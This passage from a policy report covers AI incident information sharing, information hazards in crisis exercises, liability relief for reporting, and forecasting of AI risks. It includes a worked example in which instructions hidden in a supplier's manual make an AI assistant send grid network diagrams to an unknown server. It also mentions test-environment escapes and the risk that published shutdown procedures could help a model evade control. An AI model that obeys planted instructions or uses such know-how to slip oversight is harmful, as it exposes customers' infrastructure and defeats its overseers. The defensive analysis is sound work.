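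Security clearances protect what the government tells the company. Officials investigate a person's background before letting them see the classified material their job requires. Vetting can take months, so a company can't wait for an emergency to start it, and foreign nationals, who do much of the research at AI companies, generally cannot get a clearance. A cleared security chief might therefore learn that foreign spies are inside the company's network but have no lawful way to tell the engineers who could remove them. Agencies often deal with this by writing an unclassified version of the warning that leaves out how they got the information.

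A non-disclosure agreement is a contract, so it can cover whatever the parties list in it, including biological test results that no cybersecurity law protects. Exercise organisers can use one to bar players from repeating what a rival's engineer admitted. The remedy for a breach is a lawsuit, which usually comes after the damage is done. An agreement can't override a subpoena, lawfully stop an employee from reporting a crime, or cancel a listed company's duties to investors. American listed companies must generally disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the Attorney General finds that disclosure would be too dangerous. Hoefer records that Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, so it may soon have this duty too.

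### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The most important American protection for joint work against cyberattacks is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015 (not to be confused with the agency CISA). The Congressional Research Service (CRS) sets out its main terms in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Companies may share information about cyber threats and defences with each other and with the federal government. If they follow the act's rules, nobody can sue them for doing so, under competition law or otherwise. They must remove personal information first, and what they share is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. Sharing also doesn't waive a company's legal privilege, the right to keep its lawyers' advice confidential, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through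 January 2026* explains.

The act protects a company from being sued for sharing information, but customers can still sue a developer whose carelessness let attackers in. According to CRS, the act doesn't specifically address AI. Its definitions would cover evidence that criminals are using a model to attack a power grid, but not a finding that a model gives good advice on growing a biological virus, because that isn't a cyber threat. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing wording could cover much of what AI requires (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He still wants Congress to add terms such as "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model by training another model on its answers.

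To get the full liability protection, companies generally also have to send the information through the Department of Homeland Security's channels, which CISA runs. The act lets the president designate another agency to receive reports, but not the Defense Department or the NSA. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is designing a warning system for the Super Intelligence Force. Companies that use it may therefore have less protection than those that report to CISA, unless the reports pass through CISA or Congress changes the law.

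On 8 December 2026 the act was in force but due to expire in three days. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it on 12 November. It expired again on 30 January 2026, and on 3 February the president signed a renewal to 30 September (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* adds that this renewal was retroactive to the first expiry. That did little to help companies that had to decide in October whether to share information. A stopgap funding package then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap, which would extend the act again and fund the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing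 law would get a brief reprieve*).

Few people in Congress oppose the act itself. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, has blocked a long renewal because he wants Congress to add limits on officials who press social media companies to remove posts. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups asked for a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill included the extension, but the Senate version did not. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027. Senator Maggie Hassan, whom Matishak expects to replace him, has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal.

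It is uncertain how much the lapses have reduced sharing. CRS warned that companies may be less willing to share without the act, and Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* pointed to greater legal risk, especially when companies share with each other. Daniel had seen little change among companies that already exchanged information, but he thought the uncertainty might have put off newcomers. That would be a greater problem for AI developers than for banks, which have shared information for years. Gold Eagle, the June order's clearinghouse for software flaws, also relies on the act's protections, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

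### One report through the JCDC playbook

In January 2025 CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a voluntary guide to what companies should send the agency about an AI incident and what the agency may do with that information. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries contributed through two tabletop exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

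Suppose a developer sells an AI assistant that three power companies use to search maintenance records. The developer's security staff see the assistant sending network diagrams to an unknown server. Somebody has hidden instructions in a supplier's manual, and the assistant follows them whenever it reads the file.

1. *The first message.* The developer contacts the JCDC that night. The playbook has a checklist of useful details, including what happened, how staff noticed it, which systems and customers it affected, any technical traces of the attacker, and what the company has done so far. The developer doesn't yet know who planted the instructions, so it leaves that out.
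2. *The conditions.* The developer marks the report amber and states that it is sharing under the 2015 act. It removes the names of the engineers who opened the manual, because nobody needs them to stop the attack.
3. *CISA's checks.* Analysts compare the server's address with other reports and ask for a copy of the manual. They find the same address in a report about a water company the week before.
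4. *Action.* CISA warns the water company and confirms that the three power companies know. It calls the supplier, which takes the manual down, and asks other JCDC partners to search for the hidden text. A rival developer finds it in files that its own customers have uploaded.
5. *Onward sharing.* CISA writes a green notice for the whole energy sector, after the developer agrees to the wider label. Two weeks later it publishes a clear version that describes the trick and the remedy but names no company.

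The playbook does not guarantee that the process will work this way. It describes actions that CISA may take and sets no deadlines. It also deals with cybersecurity, meaning attacks and flaws that threaten the secrecy, accuracy or availability of AI systems and their data. A developer could use it to report a stolen model, but it's a poor fit for a model that helps someone make a pathogen or one that its own developer can't control.

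It is unclear whether anyone still uses the playbook. CISA promised to update it regularly, but no revised edition seems to have appeared, and the agency hasn't publicly withdrawn the original. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA now issues fewer alerts, which he attributed to smaller budgets and fewer staff. The White House has meanwhile looked to other arrangements. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new centre for sharing information on AI threats, and Michael received his assignment in October 2026. The checklist is still useful to a company writing its own procedures, but it would be sensible to ring the contacts before relying on them.

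### Scenarios that could teach an attacker

An exercise can create sensitive information as well as use it. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *information hazard* for true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. A realistic scenario for a biological or cyber disaster may be an information hazard, because writing it requires working out how the attack could succeed.

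A Swiss government laboratory invited researchers from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to speak at a conference on the misuse of new technologies. To prepare, they changed a program that normally steered them away from toxic molecules so that it looked for toxic ones. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. Urbina and colleagues described the experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) but withheld some details. The molecules were only predictions, and making them would have been a separate and difficult task, but the researchers still had to protect the list they had created for their talk.

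Exercise organisers can reduce the danger by describing an attack's effects and leaving out its method. Health officials need to know how fast a disease spreads, how many patients die and whether existing tests detect it, but not which virus the attacker started from or what the attacker learned from the AI model. Grid operators need to know which substations are down and how long replacements will take, but organisers can describe the cause simply as "a flaw in a common controller". Organisers can leave out any detail that would not affect a player's decisions.

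Some players do need to know the attack method. A developer's staff, for example, can't say whether their monitoring would have caught a request unless they know roughly what the attacker asked. Organisers can then have a few specialists, with clearances if necessary, study the full attack in a separate room and give the other players only their conclusions. The specialists might report that the attackers needed the model for two of their five steps and that monitoring would probably have caught one of the requests. The other players can't check these conclusions, so if the specialists are wrong about the biology, the whole exercise may rest on their mistake.

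Details that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together, so somebody who did not write the scenario should read all the papers before the exercise. On the day, organisers can collect printed copies and keep phones out of the room. They should make sure nobody pastes restricted pages into a commercial chatbot for a summary.

Loss-of-control exercises raise a more unusual version of this problem because developers train their models on public text. A published account of how staff would detect and shut down a disobedient model may end up in a later model's training data. Nobody has shown that this would help a model avoid control, but leaving shutdown procedures out of the public report has little downside.

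Too much secrecy also does harm. British councils never learned what Exercise Cygnus had found about social care. Organisers can write a restricted report that describes the method and a public one that covers the failures and remedies, since an attacker learns very little from a finding such as "no one knew whom to call". Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in December 2026, when they announced that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography but did not name the algorithms.

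### Candour and enforcement

The developer's report of the hidden instructions helped CISA protect a water company, but it could also help a regulator prove that the developer had sold an unsafe product.

Developers have recently had reason to worry about this. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead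 to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so internal incident records are especially valuable to it. If a company told customers that its model was safe while its staff were recording escapes from the test environment, those records could be evidence of deception. Documents that the FTC obtains by subpoena are exempt from freedom-of-information requests under federal law, so companies that hand them over risk enforcement more than press coverage.

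In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate reports and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", a line that Stan quotes. At a meeting on 12 November it asked agencies to limit the liability of companies that report. The White House does not appear to have published this request. One of the fuller accounts, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, relies on an official who stayed anonymous because the meeting was closed. The official said that agencies' standards for taking action over cyber incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. The task force wanted limits on regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, attended the meeting, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident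 Reporting*, a summary on a software company's website.

Accounts of the meeting differ on who was supposed to benefit. The Chinese report and Emergent describe relief for AI companies. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, officials discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. They may have discussed both, but relief is easier to justify for a bank that suffered an attack than for a developer whose model carried one out.

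A White House memo of 7 December probably puts the request in writing. In it, the White House tells agencies to review their policies on cyber incidents immediately and to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, relays Bloomberg's report that agencies have a year to encourage such sharing and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they report.

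The argument for relief is that the government can't respond to an incident it never hears about, and the first to know are employees of the company that might be punished. American aviation has used a similar bargain since the 1970s. Pilots and air traffic controllers send accounts of their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it passes on the lessons. The aviation regulator agrees not to fine or suspend a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. The bargain excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also separates its work from enforcement. In a 2023 memorandum with the data-protection regulator, it agreed not to pass on what a company tells it in confidence unless the company consents.

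Critics can reply that the threat of punishment is one of the few reasons a developer has to spend money on preventing incidents. Eastland reported that the administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety only a month earlier. A company that expects trouble could also report early to get protection, and describe the incident as favorably as possible. Companies already decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*, and relief would leave those decisions with them.

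Fear of punishment may not be the main reason incidents stay hidden. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that several jurisdictions already require reports, yet the public learned of recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the developers' own announcements. It argues that existing rules don't reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated. Relief from liability wouldn't provide an investigator or lower a reporting threshold that is too high.

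Relief would work better if it protected the report but left the conduct open to punishment. A regulator could not use a company's report against the company, but could still act on evidence from a victim, a whistleblower or an inspection. The rules for protected critical infrastructure information already work roughly this way. The memo's proposal may go further, since Stan writes that a company could be shielded from legal exposure arising from the incident itself. Protection that broad would cover careless developers as well as unlucky ones.

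The memo also offers only limited protection. Federal agencies may choose not to bring cases, but the White House can't stop state attorneys general or injured customers from suing, and agencies can change their minds after the 12 months. A cautious lawyer would still prefer protection under a law passed by Congress, even one that keeps expiring.

### Warnings between rivals

Some developers now have an agreement that covers warnings like the one in the grid example. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

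- flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, such as a reliable way around its safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or tamper with it
- abilities of a model that could cause harm on a large scale

The agreement covers more than the 2015 act because it includes dangerous abilities that don't involve hacking. If one member finds that its model gives good advice on making a pathogen, the agreement lets it tell the others, but the act's protections won't apply. The members then have to rely on their contract and be careful about competition law.

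Forum members have more reason to share some warnings than others. A trick that defeats every model's safeguards threatens them all, so they gain by sharing it. A company has less reason to warn its rivals about a dangerous new ability in an unreleased model, because doing so would also reveal how advanced its research is. The forum doesn't publish these exchanges, so outsiders can't see which kind of warning members send.

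Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer signed the agreement. The agreement also can't do much about attackers who use a downloaded model. Governments are not parties to it, so a warning shared with five competitors won't reach CISA unless someone sends it there.

### Closed briefings to Congress

Legislators who decide on the 2015 act or on new AI laws need some of this information too. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings covered the cyber abilities of the companies' new models and what these meant for critical infrastructure. Anthropic was then holding back the public release of its Mythos Preview model. OpenAI said its briefing was one of several it had given to House and Senate committees in a week.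 The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, had also been talking privately with technology executives.

In a closed briefing, a company can show a danger that it could not safely describe in a public hearing. In another briefing that month, members of the committee saw how models with their safeguards removed could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary" afterwards, and Axios reports that members felt a new urgency about regulating AI.

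A company that gives such a briefing chooses what to show, and staff who cannot discuss the material with outside experts have trouble judging whether the company has exaggerated or omitted a danger. Committees can partly correct for this by also hearing from the government's own testers or a rival company. Secrecy is also less certain in Congress than in an agency. Freedom-of-information law does not apply to Congress, but the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in its proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A developer can ask a committee for confidentiality, but it has little recourse if a member makes the information public.

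## Forecasting AI risks in a form planners can use

Planners can't rehearse every disaster, so they need some idea of which ones are likely and how soon. Experts often give forecasts that are too vague to check. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, complains about phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20 percent to an 80 percent chance. An official who assumes 20 percent might do nothing while one who assumes 80 percent calls an emergency meeting, and the expert can claim to have been right whatever happens.

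The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) helps policymakers think through different ways AI could develop. But scenarios don't settle which disaster is more likely, and a department has to judge that if it can afford spare grid transformers or a stock of masks but not both.

### Writing the question

Suppose a minister worries that AI will help criminals attack the power grid. A bad forecast question would be:

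> Will AI cause a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure in the near future?

Criminals already use chatbots to write emails that trick employees into giving away passwords, so one forecaster might answer that this has already happened. Another might say it hasn't happened until a model blacks out a city by itself. If both say 50 percent, they don't agree, because they are giving the probability of different events. The question also has no deadline, so nobody can ever show that the answer is no.

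A better version would be:

> Will a cyberattack in 2027 cut off electricity to more than 50,000 customers in the United States for at least an hour, with the attackers using a general-purpose AI model to find or exploit a flaw? The answer is yes only if CISA, the FBI or the Department of Energy states publicly by 31 March 2028 that the attackers used AI in this way.

American utilities already have to report outages of that size to the Department of Energy, so there will be a record. Question writers like to use numbers that somebody else collects. *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives the example of a question about the average American price of regular gasoline in April 2026. It was resolved with the federal energy statistics figure of $4.103 a gallon.

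The better question still depends on an official statement, and the agencies may never learn how the attackers worked, or may keep it classified. A forecaster who puts the chance of such an attack at 5 percent might answer 2 percent, and a minister who sees only that figure will underestimate the danger. The writers can deal with this by splitting the question in two: how likely is a blackout caused by a cyberattack, and if one happens, how likely is an agency to say that AI was involved? RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that staff in its forecasting programme similarly broke broad questions from researchers and policymakers into smaller ones that people could forecast.

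The wording of a forecasting question can decide its answer, as a recent case from mathematics shows. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, from the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, includes a question the institute had put to its expert panel, which was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" such a problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. On that wording, the answer is plainly yes. But Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided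 the work and released the proof as computer code, so it doesn't qualify. A question about the prize money would also still be open. The Clay Institute won't pay until mathematicians understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026).

### Scoring the answers

Most tournaments score forecasts with a formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

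Brier score = (p − y)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the grid attack a probability of 0.2 scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

Forecasters do best, on average, by giving their real opinion. If a forecaster believes the chance is 0.2 and says so, the expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Saying 0.1 to sound reassuring raises it to 0.17, which is worse. Organisers average the scores over many questions, and small differences in the average matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best AI model then on the institute's leaderboard averaged 0.101. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments,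 averaged 0.081.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between different forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many disasters a 1 percent chance and another gives each of them 0.1 percent. When a disaster doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001, which is practically the same. When one does happen, they score 0.98 and just under 1.00, so the forecaster who thought it ten times as likely gets almost no credit. Other formulas reward that forecaster more, but only when a disaster happens. If nothing happened on a hundred independent questions, the evidence would still favour the 0.1 percent forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1.

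Perhaps planners could identify people who forecast short-term events well and trust their forecasts of catastrophes too. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this idea in 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change and tried to change each other's minds. They still disagreed widely about the largest risks. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

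By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had resolved. People's accuracy on them had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so a good record on short-term questions gives little reason to prefer the 0.38 percent estimate to the 3 percent one.

### Turning several forecasts into one

A planner usually has several forecasts and needs one number. In an invented example, three experts answer the grid question with 2, 5 and 20 percent. The mean is 9 percent, the median is 5 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 6 percent. To calculate the last of these, the planner turns each probability into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event won't happen (2/98, 5/95 and 20/80), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root, and converts the result back into a probability.

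Suppose CISA can spend $7 million on a measure that would cut the chance of a $10 billion loss by a hundredth, for example from 9 percent to 8.91 percent. The expected saving is the pooled chance × 0.01 × $10 billion.

| Method | Pooled chance | Expected saving | Worth $7 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 percent | $9 million | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 6 percent | about $6 million | No |
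| Median | 5 percent | $5 million | No |

The experts' forecasts are the same in every row, so the decision depends only on the method of combining them. The highest forecast raises the mean a lot, but the median would still be 5 percent if that expert had said 90. It would be more useful to find out why one expert says 20, since that expert may know of a flaw the others haven't heard about or may have misread the question. Planners can have the experts exchange reasons and forecast again. They should also choose the method before they see any forecasts, so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they want.

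There is good evidence that combining forecasts improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes how Tetlock's Good Judgment Project combined forecasts in an earlier American tournament. His team gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50 percent, so that 80 percent became 95 and 30 percent became 15. They reasoned that each person holds only part of the evidence, so the group should be more confident than its average member. The adjustment works less well when everyone has read the same news reports. It could also be dangerous when forecasting a rare catastrophe, because it would push a forecast of 6 percent towards zero.

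### The government programmes

Tetlock's team won the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran it from 2010 to 2015 to find better ways of forecasting world events. According to Arc Digital, his team was at least a third more accurate than the other research teams. IARPA later ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which paired human forecasters with computer models.

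The tournaments had much less effect on the agencies' daily work. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, partly blames the questions. Organisers needed many questions quickly, so they chose ones that were easy to write and settle but often of little use to officials. The memo also blames internal politics for the failure to get probabilities into intelligence analysis. Tetlock, who is not neutral, suspects that the tournaments embarrassed experienced analysts by exposing how inaccurate they were.

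The federation proposed a new programme in which the officials who would use the forecasts help write the questions. It suggested that the government build on the RAND Forecasting Initiative or a similar body. RAND has since closed the initiative, which began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland in 2022, and moved to RAND in 2024. According to RAND's archive, 3,433 people submitted 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, of which RAND scored 298. Researchers can still use the archive to study how the crowd's forecast changed on each scored question, but American officials can no longer submit new questions about AI to the initiative.

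RAND is still working on how to get analysts to use forecasts. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as a way to support analysts' existing methods rather than replace them. Agencies may accept this more readily than a contest their own staff could lose.

Britain's programme, Cosmic Bazaar, began in April 2020. Officials, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast on a website, using only public information, and the site ranks them by accuracy. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that, after a year, 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. About 200 took part regularly, with 30 to 40 questions open at a time. They forecast anonymously, so a junior analyst can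 disagree with a minister without being identified.

INFER (2023) reported that there were 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, and announced that the American and British programmes would ask their forecasters the same questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet. Cosmic Bazaar doesn't publish its results, so outsiders can't tell whether British officials forecast AI better than the American public did.

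The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could use such forecasts in the AI risk matrix it maintains for the whole government. Such matrices usually plot how likely each risk is against how much harm it would do, so filling one in requires estimates of likelihood. A job advertisement says AISI's matrix should become a "cornerstone product" for AI policy.

### Forecasts of AI progress have been too slow

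Forecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, specialists gave the results that AI systems later achieved an average chance of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent. They were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

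These four failures are not independent, since anyone who expected slow progress in 2022 would probably have missed all four. Forecasters also don't always underestimate technology, as the same people expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute surveys 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public every month, so planners can see how opinions change. One survey, in April and May 2026, used a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR rates software tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them, then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete reliably.

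In the survey behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the best AI model to handle tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 percent success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The report notes that METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. People with inside knowledge seem to underestimate progress too. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher writes that forecasts they made on 14 January already looked much too conservative a month later.

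Forecasters did no better on the Millennium problems. The panel's experts had given a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5 percent chance of a solution that year. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A week before Alpöge's announcement, the Metaculus forecast for Riemann was 2035, though *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that many of the forecasters had not updated their numbers for some time.

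Planners can work from the early end of a forecast's range instead of the middle. The Metaculus forecast on Millennium problems, for example, had a median of December 2035 but gave a 26.5 percent chance to a date before 2030. An agency that prepared for that possibility would have been less surprised. Planners can do this without settling whether AI is a special case, which some of the specialists Alexander spoke to doubt.

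Planners also have to check what a percentage refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its panel to predict what share of its own members would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The experts' forecast was 23 percent, which the institute first wrongly described as the probability of rapid progress. If every panellist were certain that 23 percent of colleagues would choose "rapid", the forecast would be 23 percent, but the chance of a rapid majority would be zero. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

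AI developers have played a small part in this forecasting. Some of their employees answer as individuals on the expert panel. The companies' published test results settle many of the forecasting questions, and METR needed access to Mythos to measure it. But there is no public sign that any developer regularly gives forecasters its confidential test results or records of misuse. That information would probably improve a forecast about a grid attack more than adding a hundred forecasters would.

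### Developers' tests as early warning

A developer's own tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, or is close to having one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a framework that lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Staff give the model tasks that resemble steps in an attack and compare the results with a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because the company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons.

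An alarm is useful only if it goes off some time before the danger arrives, and METR's figures suggest that there may be little time between the two. Suppose a planner had decided in April 2026 that models able to do three-hour tasks would be dangerous, and had set the alarm at two hours. The length of task that the best measured model could do rose from 1.5 hours to more than three in a single step, so the alarm and the danger would have come on the same day. Testing unfinished models during training would give officials more time, but only if they got the results before release, which depends on the agreements between companies and governments.

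A low score can be misleading too, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions or too few tools, and a determined criminal may get better results from it. A high score doesn't show that an attack is coming, because somebody still has to want to carry it out. Tests are better evidence about what a model can do than about how likely a disaster is, so planners need forecasts as well.

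### AI systems as forecasters

Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems can answer in minutes, and they are now about as accurate on ordinary questions.

The main evidence is ForecastBench, a continuing test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in the July 2026 results. The best came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also reached this level. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the answers of several models. It was the first system to rank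 above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute had expected parity later, projecting it for November in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

However, the superforecasters in the comparison last took part in 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the different questions the AI systems face. Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. The company has an obvious interest, but the institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for the autumn.

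*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found a different problem with the market questions, which is that forecasters are given the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August, none reliably beat that price, and 442 did worse. A system can therefore score well by staying close to the market. When planners ask about an attack on a regional grid, there will seldom be a market price for the system to copy.

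A Metaculus contest compared people and AI systems more directly, by having both answer the same questions in the same season. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be significant. In the spring of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) also reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

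Accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to disasters. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had 28 models forecast the future of a simulated strategy game. The more capable models did better on short-range questions (a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but worse on the longest-range ones (−0.42). The same reversal appeared in simulated epidemics and in real data on Covid-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. All of these involve growth that accelerates and then may suddenly break. The more capable models spotted the growth but extended it too far, so their high-end estimates were much too high. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation but still followed the trend, giving a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

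The usual scoring hid this failure. When the question is whether an epidemic will exceed 10,000 cases, forecasts of 12,000 and 12 million both count as a yes, even though the difference is enormous for a hospital. Merrill and colleagues recommend that testers also ask for a range of numbers and score it with a rule that, in effect, adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. Planners who use AI forecasts of casualties or losses should do the same.

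AI systems can also be much too cautious when forecasting AI itself. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05 percent, even though the proof already existed. Claude also called any estimate above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

Planners mostly want to know what would happen if they took a particular action, and AI systems are less proven at answering such conditional questions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. Even a correct answer can mislead planners about the effect of an action. Suppose a system correctly forecasts that a grid attack is more likely in months when the government orders a model offline. That could be true simply because officials give such orders when they already expect an attack, and the order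 itself might still reduce the danger. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see what difference it makes.

### Asking insurers what a disaster would cost

The earlier example assumed a $10 billion loss, but planners need an estimate of the loss as much as they need its probability. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government ask insurers for such estimates, as it already does for terrorism.

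Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after the attacks of September 11. Insurers must offer businesses cover against terrorism, and the government pays most of the losses above a certain threshold. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed attack scenario and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives exact coordinates for the crash, so each insurer can look up which of its customers would suffer damage. The insurers then calculate the total loss and how much of it they and the government would each pay. An outside statistical firm combines the answers and removes the companies' names before the Treasury sees them.

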